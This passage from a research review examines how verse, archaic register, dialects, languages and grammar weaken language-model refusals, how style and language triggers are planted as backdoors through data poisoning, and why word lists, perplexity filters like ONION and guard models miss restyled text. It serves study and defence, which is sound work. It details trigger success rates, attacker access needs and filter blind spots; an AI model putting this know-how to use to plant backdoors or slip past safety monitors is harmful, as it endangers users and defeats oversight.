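| Poetry | 93.5 to 100 | 3.0 to 17.0 |
| Informal | 81.5 to 92.0 | 2.0 to 9.5 |
| Structure | 86.5 to 100 | 2.5 to 36.5 |
| Legal | 88.0 to 97.5 | 11.0 to 73.5 |

The Bible and Shakespeare styles are effective triggers, but the legal style is a poor one. With Llama 3.1 8B, 73.5% of ordinary support tickets set off the planted sentence, compared with only 13% of general instructions. Support tickets are often fairly formal, and the model had probably learned something closer to "formal" than to "legal". A trigger that looks precise during training can therefore be very imprecise in a new setting, and the attacker may not know what that setting will be.

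The behavior was also hard to plant. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with the simple objective alone, the Bible style succeeded 50.5% of the time on general instructions and the other five styles between 1.5% and 11%. The planted sentence is a small part of a long answer, so getting it wrong adds little to the loss. The researchers had to add loss terms that depended directly on the planted sentence, which raised the rates to between 63% and 96%. Someone who can only contribute data can't add such terms.

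The other method planted the behavior through hidden instructions in the model's configuration and left its parameters unchanged. On the support tickets, it succeeded between 59.5% and 91.5% of the time with GPT-4, depending on which of the six styles was used. Results were erratic with GPT-3.5, where the rate was 94.5% for the structure style but only 3% for Shakespeare. With Phi-4, the rate did not exceed 41%. Jiali Wei and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable to hidden instructions because they are better at understanding and following them. That is plausible, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

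A less powerful attacker may still succeed with a different kind of trigger. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, assumed that the attacker controls only a small part of the fine-tuning data. They rewrote 364 of about 36,400 instructions in an emotional tone, such as hostile or humble, and paired them with a chosen response. They report that the trigger worked more than 98.25% of the time on their four main models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, usually with little loss of ordinary ability. This is consistent with the difficulty that Jiali Wei and colleagues had, because here the chosen response replaced the whole answer instead of adding one sentence to it.

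Liu and colleagues argue that the models learned the emotion rather than particular words, since none of the word-level features they checked fully accounted for the effect. However, in their published example, the hostile version of a request to correct a sentence has capital letters, swearing and exclamation marks. Another rewrite is so garbled that it turns the instruction into a different request. The researchers scored each rewrite for similarity of meaning, but when no candidate passed, they kept the best one anyway. The models may have learned a combination of tone, typography and garbled instructions.

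### Dialects and languages as triggers

An attacker who uses biblical style as a trigger usually has to write the triggering text. If the trigger is a dialect or a language, its ordinary speakers set off the misbehavior whenever they use the model, and the misbehavior harms them.

In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) took an ordinary fine-tuning dataset and added prompts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) paired with toxic, stereotyped responses. They then gave the models the same prompts in AAVE and in standard American English, and scored the responses with an automatic toxicity classifier. The first four rows of the table are from a set of about 4,000 clean examples, and the last three are from a set of about 15,000.

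| Poisoned examples | Llama 3.2 1B, toxicity (AAVE, standard) | Llama 3.2 3B, toxicity (AAVE, standard) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.3 | 5.3, 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.0, 0.0 | 1.8, 1.7 |
| 40 | 8.0, 1.8 | 3.4, 1.2 |
| 200 | 23.8, 11.5 | 35.1, 4.5 |
| 50 (larger set) | 1.0, 0.6 | 16.6, 0.4 |
| 100 (larger set) | 4.4, 0.6 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| 200 (larger set) | 66.1, 7.4 | 2.4, 1.8 |

Toxicity was higher for AAVE in every row, and in some rows the gap was very large, but the results do not support Abbas and colleagues' more specific conclusions. With 4 or 40 poisoned examples, the 3B model was less toxic for AAVE than with none, contrary to their claim that even minimal poisoning raises toxicity. With 200 examples in the larger set, toxicity was 66.1 for the small model and 2.4 for the large one, although they write that the larger model amplifies the effect. These swings suggest that a single training run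 is a noisy measurement. The smaller model's toxicity for standard English also rose, from 0.3 to 11.5.

The poisoned models also produced racial slurs that were not in the poisoned data, in response to prompts the clean models had refused. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the poisoning weakened the models' refusal training, so the models produced material they had learned in pretraining. If so, an attacker who plants insults aimed at one group may make the model less safe in general.

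*BadLingual* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the language of the prompt as the trigger. A poisoned model might insult users who write in German or give them wrong answers, while treating everyone else normally. In tests covering 15 languages, poisoning 5% of the training data was usually enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time on the task the researchers had poisoned. The coverage view cannot explain this, because an attacker can turn languages with plenty of training text, such as German and French, into triggers just as easily as languages with little.

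But the trigger depended on the type of question as well as the use of French. When models were poisoned on one set of common-sense questions, French triggered the planted answer 97% of the time on that set, 74% on school science questions and only 6% on questions about everyday physical situations. The average across six tasks was 37.6%. Wang and colleagues developed a further training method that raised success by up to 37 points, but an attacker must control the training process to use it. An attacker who could only poison the data and didn't know what users would ask might get a backdoor that rarely worked.

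### Triggers that differ from the ones in the training data

A model may learn a narrower trigger than the attacker intended, as happened with French. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested this with a trigger that cites a numbered section of an internet standard. The researchers expected the model to learn the general pattern, so that any technical authority followed by a section number would work. After testing 42 variants, they rejected that hypothesis in favor of a narrower one. This suggests that a form can fail as a trigger when the model can more easily memorize some of the words.

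*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning may not confine bad behavior to the context in which the model learned it. When the researchers added a training term that preserved the model's default behavior, the misbehavior became more specific to its trigger but no less frequent when the trigger was present (62.7% of responses on average, compared with 61.4% without the term). The triggers were different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, so the result may not apply exactly to verse or register.

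A trigger can work without ever appearing in the fine-tuning data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film, where the character protects people. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the release year of the first film, in which the character is a killer, it adopted malevolent goals. The model had inferred both the trigger and the behavior by combining harmless examples with what it had already learned about the films. Searching the fine-tuning data for a trigger paired with bad behavior would therefore not reveal the backdoor, because the data contained neither.

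The trigger in that experiment was a date, but another experiment in the same paper is closer to register. After the researchers fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds, it answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and cited the telegraph as a recent invention. This change in behavior was general and needed no trigger, so it was not a backdoor. But an archaic register could conceivably serve as an inferred trigger, because a model already associates such a register with a period and its attitudes, though no one seems to have demonstrated this.

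### How practical the attack is

The weakest attackers in these studies can only add text to a dataset. About 70 correctly labelled reviews were enough to plant a trigger in a classifier in the best case, and a few hundred instructions were enough for chat models. Both figures come from small fine-tuning datasets, where a few hundred examples are a noticeable share. Pretraining datasets are far larger. Abbas and colleagues cite earlier work in which controlling 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough to plant lasting behaviors, but 0.1% of a trillion words is a billion words.

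Publishing a poisoned model gives an attacker much more control, because they can choose the training method as well as the data and test the trigger before release. Jiali Wei and colleagues, whose results are the strongest for style triggers in generated text, assume this kind of access. The attack threatens people who download a modified model from a source they can't check. Users of a major company's own model would be exposed only if someone poisoned its training data or had access inside the company.

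Accidental activation is a bigger obstacle than the low rates for the Bible style suggest. If a share q of all inputs contains the trigger, s is the trigger success rate and f is the false activation rate, then the share of activations that the attacker actually caused is

$$\frac{q\,s}{q\,s+(1-q)\,f}$$

For a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with the Bible style, s was 99% and f was 1.5%. If one ticket in a thousand came from the attacker, the attacker's tickets would trigger only about 6% of the planted sentences. The other 94% would appear in replies to ordinary customers, about 15 times per thousand tickets, and someone would probably notice a strange web address that often. Few customers write in biblical English, so most of these false activations must come from imprecise learning rather than natural use of the style. An emotional trigger would have both problems, since angry customers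 are common. An attacker who chooses a dialect or a language as the trigger wants ordinary users to activate it, but the affected speakers may then notice and complain.

Planted triggers are a poor explanation for the failures of unmodified commercial models. Bisconti and colleagues tested models from nine companies, and verse raised the average rate of unsafe answers for all nine. To cause this, an attacker would have had to poison each company's training separately, or poison data that all of them used, and make the models willing to answer harmful requests of every kind when written in verse. Gaps in refusal training explain the same pattern with far fewer assumptions.

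No one seems to have reported a backdoor triggered by style, register or dialect in a product outside research. The closest case is Gaperon, a family of language models with up to 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining, and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) uses the models to study how such triggers work. In Gaperon-8B, a Latin phrase of nine tokens (words or pieces of words) makes the model switch from English to French. The trigger is a fixed phrase, not Latin in general, but it shows that a developer can build a backdoor into a model during pretraining.

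The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because someone who doesn't know the trigger would have to find it by chance. Looking inside the model may not help much either. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) used simple classifiers to identify the language of a text from Gaperon-8B's internal state. After the trigger, these classifiers still indicated English through the middle and late layers, even though the model was about to answer in French.

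## The view that form itself does little of the work

A skeptic can doubt that models respond to form itself, which the explanations based on mismatched generalization, learned cues and planted triggers all assume. Rewriting a request in verse also changes its vocabulary, length and directness, and any of these changes could lead to an unsafe answer without rhyme or meter. The skeptic can add that some changes of form don't make models less safe on average, and that some supposed backdoor triggers also work on models that nobody has poisoned.

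### Taking poems apart

Sorokoletova and colleagues tested the components of verse on Qwen3-14B, using 30 requests, each in a prose and a verse version. They removed one device at a time from poems that had drawn unsafe answers, and added the same device to prose that the model had handled safely. The devices included alliteration, archaic words, inverted word order, rhyme, meter, stanza form and imagery. On average, changing a single device reversed the outcome for about 16% of the prompts, or roughly 5 in 30, whether they removed or added it.

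Removing rhyme turned 5 of the 30 unsafe answers into refusals. Adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but the researchers traced all seven changes to vocabulary. To make the lines rhyme, they had replaced explicit words that usually set off a refusal. This is easy to do by accident. In a verse about baking, "flour" might become "powder white" because the line has to rhyme with "night".

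They then changed the vocabulary on purpose. Moving the explicit terms from the prose into the poems changed the outcomes consistently, but swapping in fairly neutral terms did not. They give no counts for this test, so the size of the effect is unknown.

These results favor wording over rhyme, but the experiment was small, with 30 pairs on one model. The researchers started from unsafe poems and safe prose, so any change in outcome had to be in the direction they were looking for. They didn't report a control in which they reworded the prompts but kept every device, so we can't tell whether 5 in 30 is the effect of rhyme or just of rewording a borderline prompt. Restoring explicit words can also make a vague request clear, so it changes more than vocabulary.

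Sorokoletova and colleagues attribute the effect to accumulated stylistic irregularities combined with the loss of explicit words, so vocabulary is only part of their explanation. In their main example, a poem still drew an unsafe answer after they removed several metrical devices, and the model responded safely only when almost nothing poetic was left. By then the prompt was close to a plain statement of the request, so the change in vocabulary could explain the result just as well. In other variations on the same request, adding or removing purely figurative language made no difference.

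### Attention to verse

The researchers also examined Qwen's attention weights as it wrote the first 50 tokens of each answer, this time for the whole converted benchmark. The model has 40 layers, each with 40 attention heads that run in parallel and spread their weight over the text. To compare prompts of different lengths, the researchers kept the largest weight that any head in a layer gave each token of the prompt. They then averaged these weights within each combination of three stages of the answer, four groups of layers and six kinds of token: figurative language, the harmful request itself, scene-setting, technical terms, function words such as "the", and punctuation. This produced 72 averages for each prompt.

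From these numbers, a simple classifier could distinguish verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Similar classifiers predicted whether the model's answer would be unsafe with only about 67% accuracy for prose and 66% for verse, when guessing would be right about half the time. Sorokoletova and colleagues infer that the model processes verse differently from prose, but that this difference is mostly separate from whatever leads it to refuse. On this view, the model's unsafe answers to poems don't result from a failure to recognize verse.

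The classifier recognized verse almost perfectly, but it could have relied largely on length and layout rather than rhyme or metaphor. The poems were 3.3 times as long as the prose on average. Each attention head's weights add up to one, so a token in a longer text tends to get less weight, and averaging over tokens doesn't remove this difference. The strongest predictor of format was attention to punctuation, a category that included line breaks.

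The weak prediction of safety doesn't show that verse has little effect either. The researchers trained separate safety classifiers for prose and verse, so neither could measure the difference between the two. They also suggest that parts of the network other than attention may determine whether the model refuses.

### How much a single word matters

There is more direct evidence about vocabulary from ordinary prose. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how refusal depends on single words in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They added either a harm-related word or a neutral word of similar length to the same prompt, and compared the model's internal states just before it began to answer:

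$$D_{pw}=h^{\text{harm}}_{pw}-h^{\text{neutral}}_{pw}$$

Here h is the internal state, p is the prompt and w is the pair of words. Averaging D over 96 prompts and 24 pairs gave a direction shared by the harm-related words. Pushing a model's state along this direction raised refusals by 4 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. Pushing it the other way undid between 41% and 92% of the rise caused by an added harm-related word. The direction therefore causally affects refusal.

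Adding an irrelevant word to the end of harmful requests that the models had previously answered raised refusals by 10 to 49 points. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the most alarming word in a harmful request with a milder synonym, and refusals fell by 8 to 23 points. They couldn't do this for about a quarter of the requests, because no milder word had the same meaning.

But the harmfulness of the responses rose by at most four points after these replacements, so many of the lost refusals apparently became harmless answers. A single synonym therefore has a much smaller effect than verse, which raised Qwen3-14B's rate of unsafe answers by more than 36 points, though verse usually changes many words at once. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) removed overtly alarming language from prose requests, and the average attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.9%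 to 87.5% on one benchmark. They also changed the setting of each request, so this does not test wording alone.

Zhang and colleagues' work may also explain why attention predicted unsafe answers so poorly. In Qwen3.5-4B, the one model they examined in this detail, attention to the harm-related word directly contributed only 1% of the shift toward refusal. Later parts of the network that process each token separately contributed 73%. If Qwen3-14B works the same way, its attention weights would be a poor guide to whether it refuses.

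### Why vocabulary is not the whole explanation

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested whether models refuse requests only because of alarming words. It used 480 prompts in four equal groups, harmful or harmless and with or without alarming language. In a statistical model of the results, harmful content multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167 (a coefficient of 5.12), and alarming language multiplied them by about 9 (a coefficient of 2.20).

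This is good evidence against the idea that refusal is just a reaction to keywords. It is weaker evidence about poems, because the purpose of the harmful prompts without alarming words could still be explicit. The design may also understate the effect of vocabulary, because the harmless but alarming prompts came from a benchmark of safe prompts that sound dangerous, and many of those prompts contained none of the words on the researchers' list.

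The vocabulary explanation also has difficulty accounting for the results of Zhang and colleagues. They scanned more than 71,000 words for their effect on the internal state, and the words that shifted it furthest from refusal named literary styles or playful tones. Adding such words to harmful requests lowered refusals by 19 points compared with neutral words of the same length, even though the explicit vocabulary remained. Words the researchers had expected to reassure the models, such as "educational" and "professional", did not lower refusals. The models usually carried out the request in the style the added word named, so the results show the effect of asking for a form but not what happens when the request itself is written in that form.

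The grammar experiment by Klerings and colleagues is stronger evidence against this view. The models were far less safe with conditionals than with commands, even though the two forms can share their main content words. Adding refusals in other grammatical forms to the training data removed most of the difference. Differences in alarming words can't easily explain either result.

Wording and form are also hard to separate as causes, because form can change the wording. A person who writes in rhyme can't easily keep every explicit word, so verse may lead to unsafe answers by replacing explicit words with indirect ones. In that case, the same indirect words in prose should have a similar effect, and a poem that keeps the explicit words should get a refusal. This would still be a kind of mismatched generalization, since the model would have learned to refuse harmful requests only when they contain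 explicit words. But developers would need to add indirect requests of every kind to refusal training, and adding explicit requests in verse would do little.

### Five versions of the same request

The second reason for skepticism is that no form may be reliably worse than another. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 370 harmful requests from two benchmarks, each in five versions: the original English, a paraphrase made by translating into another language and back, a Chinese translation, an English sentence with some phrases in Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Every model received the same texts, so a model's skill at rewriting couldn't affect the result.

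The researchers compared each of the four new versions with the original on each model, for a total of 20 comparisons. They used McNemar's test to check whether, among the requests whose outcome changed, more changed in one direction than chance would explain. Only six comparisons were significant after correction for the number of tests, and in five of these the new version was safer. In the sixth, GPT-4o mini in Chinese, 24 requests became unsafe and 2 became safe.

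These tests could miss a moderate effect. In a typical comparison only 26 requests changed, and the test could reliably detect only a split of about 20 to 6 or wider. Some of the apparent gains in safety are also doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71% of the original requests but only 59% of the Chinese ones, though its unsafe answers fell from 15% to 8%. The share of responses that were neither refusals nor unsafe must therefore have risen from about 14% to 34%. The researchers limited every response to 256 tokens, and they acknowledge that this could cut off an answer before it became harmful.

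An unchanged average can also hide many changes in individual outcomes. Suppose that a model gives unsafe answers to 10 of 100 requests, and that rewording makes 5 of those safe and 5 others unsafe. The rate is still 10%, but 15 requests now get an unsafe answer in at least one version. Zhou and colleagues measure this with the union of forms:

$$\text{union}=\frac{\text{requests with an unsafe answer in at least one form}}{\text{requests tested}}$$

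The table compares the union with the original wording and with whichever single form had the highest rate. The last two columns show how often a request was safe in the original but unsafe in another form, and how often a model answered a harmless request in the original but refused it in another form.

| Model | Original, % unsafe | Worst form, % unsafe | Union, % unsafe | Newly unsafe, % | Harmless requests newly refused, % |
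|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

A union can only grow as researchers add more versions, so some of this increase could come from giving each model five chances to answer unsafely instead of one. To check this, Zhou and colleagues sent each request five times in its original wording to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, at the lowest randomness setting. DeepSeek's answers almost always differed in wording, but none of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe with either model. For these two models, the newly unsafe answers therefore came from the change of form. The researchers didn't repeat this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest increase.

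Changes in meaning don't explain the increase either. A judge model rated the intent as intact in 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions, and in 82% of the indirect questions. When the researchers kept only the versions that passed, Gemini 2.5 Pro's union fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%. The same model judged both intent and safety, so its mistakes could affect both measures, although its safety ratings agreed well with a human annotator's.

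Form affects individual requests, but in ways that are hard to predict. The outcomes were not completely random, since the forms tended to fail on the same requests. If they had failed independently, the share of requests that failed in at least one form would have been between 26% and 58%, but it was between 12% and 28%. Testing a single form found only about 53% of those requests on average, while testing three found about 85%.

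The results for harmless requests suggest that the problem goes beyond safety. When prompts were reworded, models switched to refusing the 250 harmless ones about as often as they switched to giving unsafe answers to the harmful ones, and more often in the case of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The two sets cover different subjects, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but this pattern would appear if models were inconsistent across rewordings. If the new wording acted as a learned cue for answering, refusals of harmless requests should become less common.

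These findings count against the idea that every departure from standard wording weakens refusal, but they are much weaker evidence about unusual forms. None of the five versions used verse, an archaic register or a low-resource language. Three of the four new versions relied on the same machine-translation software, and Chinese has plenty of training text. Mismatched generalization predicts only a small effect for forms this familiar.

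### Plain and reworked requests in Chinese dialects

In *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, Xu (2026) tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner on 50 harmful requests in Shanghainese, Cantonese and classical Chinese, an archaic register. Earlier work had combined the register with changes of role, setting and metaphor. To separate their effects, Xu compared plain translations with versions that an automated system had reworked.

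Plain translations rarely got unsafe answers. GPT-4o gave an unsafe answer to 2% of the requests in each of the three varieties, and DeepSeek-Reasoner to 8% in classical Chinese, 4% in Shanghainese and none in Cantonese. Plain requests in English and Mandarin got unsafe answers 0% to 6% of the time. With 50 requests, 8% is four answers, so classical Chinese had no clear effect of its own. The reworked requests succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, whether they were in a dialect or in Mandarin. Another set, with no reference to Chinese culture, succeeded equally often in English.

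This is close to the comparison of blunt and indirect requests that the earlier studies of classical Chinese lacked, and it supports the skeptical view. For these two models, the register was neither necessary nor sufficient. On GPT-4o, the attack needed an average of 1.2 attempts with the English version and 2.6 with the original classical Chinese method, so the register didn't make it more efficient either.

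The figures near 100% are less reliable than the low ones. GPT-4o was both a tested model and the judge, and keywords could earn an answer a bonus that helped it reach the threshold for success. In a sample of 216 answers to plain and reworked requests, GPT-4o counted only about 5% as successes without the bonus, while a second judge counted about 45%. Because almost every reworked request succeeded, the experiment couldn't have detected any further effect of the dialect. Its result also doesn't extend to languages such as Yoruba, in which explicit translated requests did raise the rate of harmful answers for some models.

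### Triggers that fool unpoisoned classifiers

The third skeptical argument is that a backdoor trigger's high success rate may include outputs the model would have given without the backdoor, because restyled text can also fool unpoisoned classifiers.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a simple correction. Researchers train one model on the poisoned data and another on clean data, then test both on the same triggered texts:

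$$\text{difference}=\left|\text{rate}_{\text{poisoned model}}-\text{rate}_{\text{clean model}}\right|$$

Each rate is the share of triggered texts to which the model gives the attacker's label. Only the difference between the rates counts as the backdoor's effect. The clean model serves as the baseline, as prose does in a study of jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues applied this test to the attacks from *Hidden Killer* and *Mind the Style of Text!*, and to an older attack that inserts fixed words. The table shows some of their results for BERT.

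| Trigger | Task | Clean model, % | Poisoned model, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry style | Film reviews | 79.5 | 93.4 | 13.9 |
| Bible style | Film reviews | 80.0 | 94.7 | 14.7 |
| Bible style | Hate speech | 89.6 | 90.7 | 1.1 |
| Sentence structure | Film reviews | 25.5 | 98.2 | 72.7 |
| Sentence structure | Offensive language | 3.8 | 99.2 | 95.4 |
| Inserted word | Film reviews | 8.9 | 100.0 | 91.1 |

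The criticism therefore applies much more to style than to syntax. A planted sentence structure accounted for most of the measured success, while a planted style seemed to add little to what the clean model already did.

Shen and colleagues give two reasons for the clean model's behavior. Some restyled texts are too unlike the training data for the model to classify reliably, and they identified 21% of the film reviews in poetry style as such texts. In other cases the rewriting changes the sentiment, so the attacker's label becomes correct. One example is "this is the great work of polanski", which any classifier should call favorable. Annotators who read Qi and colleagues' adversarial rewrites had found the same problem.

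You et al. point out that obvious profanity makes the abusive texts in one hate speech dataset very easy to recognize, so a classifier trained on it learns little about implied abuse. A rewrite that removes the profanity may then get past the classifier without any backdoor. This resembles the vocabulary explanation for verse, in which a model fails to detect harmful content because the usual words are gone.

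However, the clean model's success rates for style are suspiciously high. When You and colleagues used similar software to poison 1% of the film-review data, Bible style succeeded only 19% of the time. If a clean model already mislabelled 80% of such reviews, a little poisoning should not have reduced the rate. The hate-speech figures also look too high. Qi and colleagues fooled unpoisoned models on at most 59% of texts with up to 50 attempts per text, while Shen and colleagues report about 90% with a single rewrite. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) found that a style trigger for hate speech almost never worked with 0.5% of the data poisoned, but worked 60% of the time with 10%.

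Those studies differ in their poisoning methods and may differ in their target labels, but the gaps are large. One possible cause is that Shen and colleagues counted texts that already belonged to the target class, which even a perfect classifier would give the attacker's label. They define the success rate over all triggered texts and don't mention leaving any out. *BITE* (2022), another study of text backdoors, counts only texts from other classes. Comparing with a clean model is a good idea, but these numbers probably understate how much a planted style contributes.

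Subtracting the clean model's rate can also understate a backdoor's effect when that rate is high. If a clean model gives the attacker's label to 80% of the texts, even a perfect backdoor can add only 20 points. For Bible style on film reviews, the poisoned model gained 14.7 of the 20 points available, or about 74%. The model may have learned the backdoor quite well, although the attacker had little need for it on this test.

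Ordinary misclassification also can't explain planted behavior that an unmodified model would almost never produce, such as naming the website that Jiali Wei and colleagues planted. Their high success rates for biblical style must therefore come almost entirely from the planted behavior, even if the models learned some telltale words instead of the whole style.

### Why the effects reported for verse are larger

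The backdoor criticism has little direct bearing on the verse results, since nobody had poisoned the models and the converted benchmark had a prose baseline. Zhou and colleagues' findings seem to conflict more with the verse results. They suggest that earlier studies found larger effects because they tested older models and didn't check whether rewriting had preserved the intent. The age of the models can't explain the contrast with verse, because both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Bisconti and colleagues' study, verse raised Pro's rate of unsafe answers from 10% to 67% and Flash's from 8% to 66%. None of Zhou and colleagues' four rewritten forms raised the rate for either model.

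The two studies also define unsafe answers differently. Zhou and colleagues required useful harmful content, while Bisconti and colleagues also counted "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request". A model that discusses a poem cooperatively without giving useful details might count as unsafe only under the second definition. But even if Zhou and colleagues had counted every response except a refusal as unsafe, the largest rise in any of their 20 comparisons would have been 13 points, far less than the rises of 57 and 58 points for the two Gemini models in verse. Counting this way also removes most of the effect of the 256-token limit, because a refusal usually comes at the start of a response.

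The choice of requests probably doesn't explain the gap either. The two studies used different benchmarks, but their rates on the original wording were broadly similar, at 10% and 15% for Gemini Pro and 8% and 15% for Gemini Flash. If one benchmark had contained much easier requests, these rates should have been further apart.

The most likely explanation is how the researchers rewrote the requests. Machine translation tends to keep a request about as explicit and direct as it was. The verse converter had to use imagery, metaphor or rhythm, and was probably also told to disguise the request. The poems therefore lost many explicit words, and some may have become slightly different requests that models were more likely to answer.

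Xu's results fit this explanation, since plain translations had little effect while reworked requests succeeded in every language variety. The verse conversions resemble the reworked requests more than the plain translations. This weakens the claim that poetic form alone caused the measured rise for verse, though the rise itself largely stands. Indirect wording probably accounts for a large part of it, and rhyme for very little. We still don't know whether meter and line breaks add anything, because no one seems to have tested enough poems that state their requests as bluntly as the prose.

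## Why filters that look for harmful content or odd words miss restyled text

A company that deploys a language model can back up the model's own refusals by filtering prompts before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. Anyone who downloads a model can also scan it for planted triggers. But if verse weakens refusal largely by replacing explicit words with indirect ones, a filter that looks for explicit words will have the same weakness as the model.

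### Word lists

The simplest filter blocks any text that contains a word on a list. With "yeast" on the list, it would catch "How can I bake bread without yeast?" but not the biblical version, which uses "leaven", or the version in Cyrillic letters. A longer list catches more, including more harmless text.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured this with HurtLex, a published list of offensive words in more than 50 languages. Their test sentences, in 11 languages, are deliberately hard. The hateful ones contain no slurs or insults, and the harmless ones share vocabulary with hate, for instance by quoting an insult to condemn it. In English, HurtLex flagged 53% of the harmless sentences and only 39% of the hateful ones. When the researchers put very common words back on the list, it flagged 54% of the hateful sentences but also 70% of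 the harmless ones. It flagged none of the Hindi sentences, because they are in Latin letters and the Hindi list is in native script.

### Perplexity and ONION

Other filters look for odd text instead of harmful text. They are mainly a defense against backdoors, because early triggers were nonsense words such as "cf". The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text badly:

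$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here n is the number of words, and p is the probability the language model assigns to each word given the words before it. If every word has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

ONION, a defense from 2020, computes the perplexity of a text with each word deleted in turn. If deleting a word lowers the perplexity sharply, ONION removes that word before the text reaches the protected model. In an invented example, each ordinary word in "The dough cf needs an hour to rise" has a probability of 1/20, and "cf" has a probability of 1/100,000. The perplexity is 58 with "cf" and 20 without it, so ONION removes the word. But a trigger can also be the order of the clauses, such as a subordinate clause at the start: "If you give the dough an hour, it will rise." Every word here is likely in its position,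 and no single deletion lowers the perplexity much, so ONION leaves the clause order intact.

Qi and colleagues found this in *Hidden Killer*. Across three classifiers and three tasks, ONION cut the average success rate of inserted-word triggers from 98% to 49%, while the sentence-structure trigger still succeeded 91% to 99% of the time. A filter that rejects whole texts with high perplexity would do no better, because film reviews with the planted sentence structure had an average perplexity of only 187, compared with 224 for ordinary reviews and 302 for reviews with an inserted word. The 187 is low partly because the researchers had discarded paraphrases with very high perplexity, but a real attacker could do the same.

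Newer style triggers are at least as hard to catch this way. Jiali Wei and colleagues report that ONION flagged 78.5% to 83% of texts with an inserted word, but none of the texts in biblical style. It flagged 1.5% to 3% of clean texts, so the biblical texts looked slightly less suspicious than clean ones. Among the style triggers, ONION flagged the informal style most often, at up to 11%. On one dataset, texts in the step-by-step style had an average perplexity of 10.75, compared with 19.12 for clean text.

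Perplexity filters have the opposite problem with low-resource languages, where they flag harmless text. A language model trained on little Igala will likely assign low probability to most Igala sentences, so the filter would block ordinary speakers along with any attackers.

### Guard models that check prompts

Guard models are trained on labelled examples, so they could in principle recognize a harmful purpose in any wording. They may still miss a restyled prompt because they rely mostly on vocabulary, because they had too little training in the language or register, or because they are worse at interpreting text than the model they protect, which is usually much larger.

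The best evidence for the vocabulary explanation comes from *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), which tested four guards on harmful requests at three levels of bluntness. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the mildest versions, 77% of the middle ones and 94% of the bluntest. Part of the problem is the guard's threshold for flagging requests. Even at the mildest level, it scored a harmful request higher than a harmless one 70% of the time, so it detected some sign of harm, but loosening the threshold didn't close the gap. Blunter wording can also make a person's purpose clearer, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary.

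More worryingly, the guards tended to miss the same requests as the model, and a filter is useful only when it catches what the model lets through. Among the mildest versions, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the requests that the model refused but only 4% of those it answered. Of 344 mild requests that the model answered, Llama Guard 3 passed 321, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the best of the four guards, passed 153. Monitors that look at a model's internal state have the same problem. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), three open models answered 366, 411 and 568 persuasively worded harmful requests that both an internal monitor and Llama Guard 3 had passed.

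For low-resource languages, a lack of training is the more natural explanation. Studies usually report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of flags that are correct (precision) with the share of harmful texts that the guard flags (recall):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The most dramatic drop comes from *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), where the F1 score of one guard, Nvidia's NeMoGuard 8B, fell from 36.94 in English to 1.41 in African languages. The researchers started from questions by 155 experts in six African countries. For each question, language models wrote a policy and two conversations, one that followed the policy and one that broke it. The researchers then machine-translated the policies and conversations into ten African languages. The table shows F1 for some of the 15 models. The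 last five rows are general-purpose models or guards built to apply a user-supplied policy.

| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
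| gpt-oss 20B | 98.5 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
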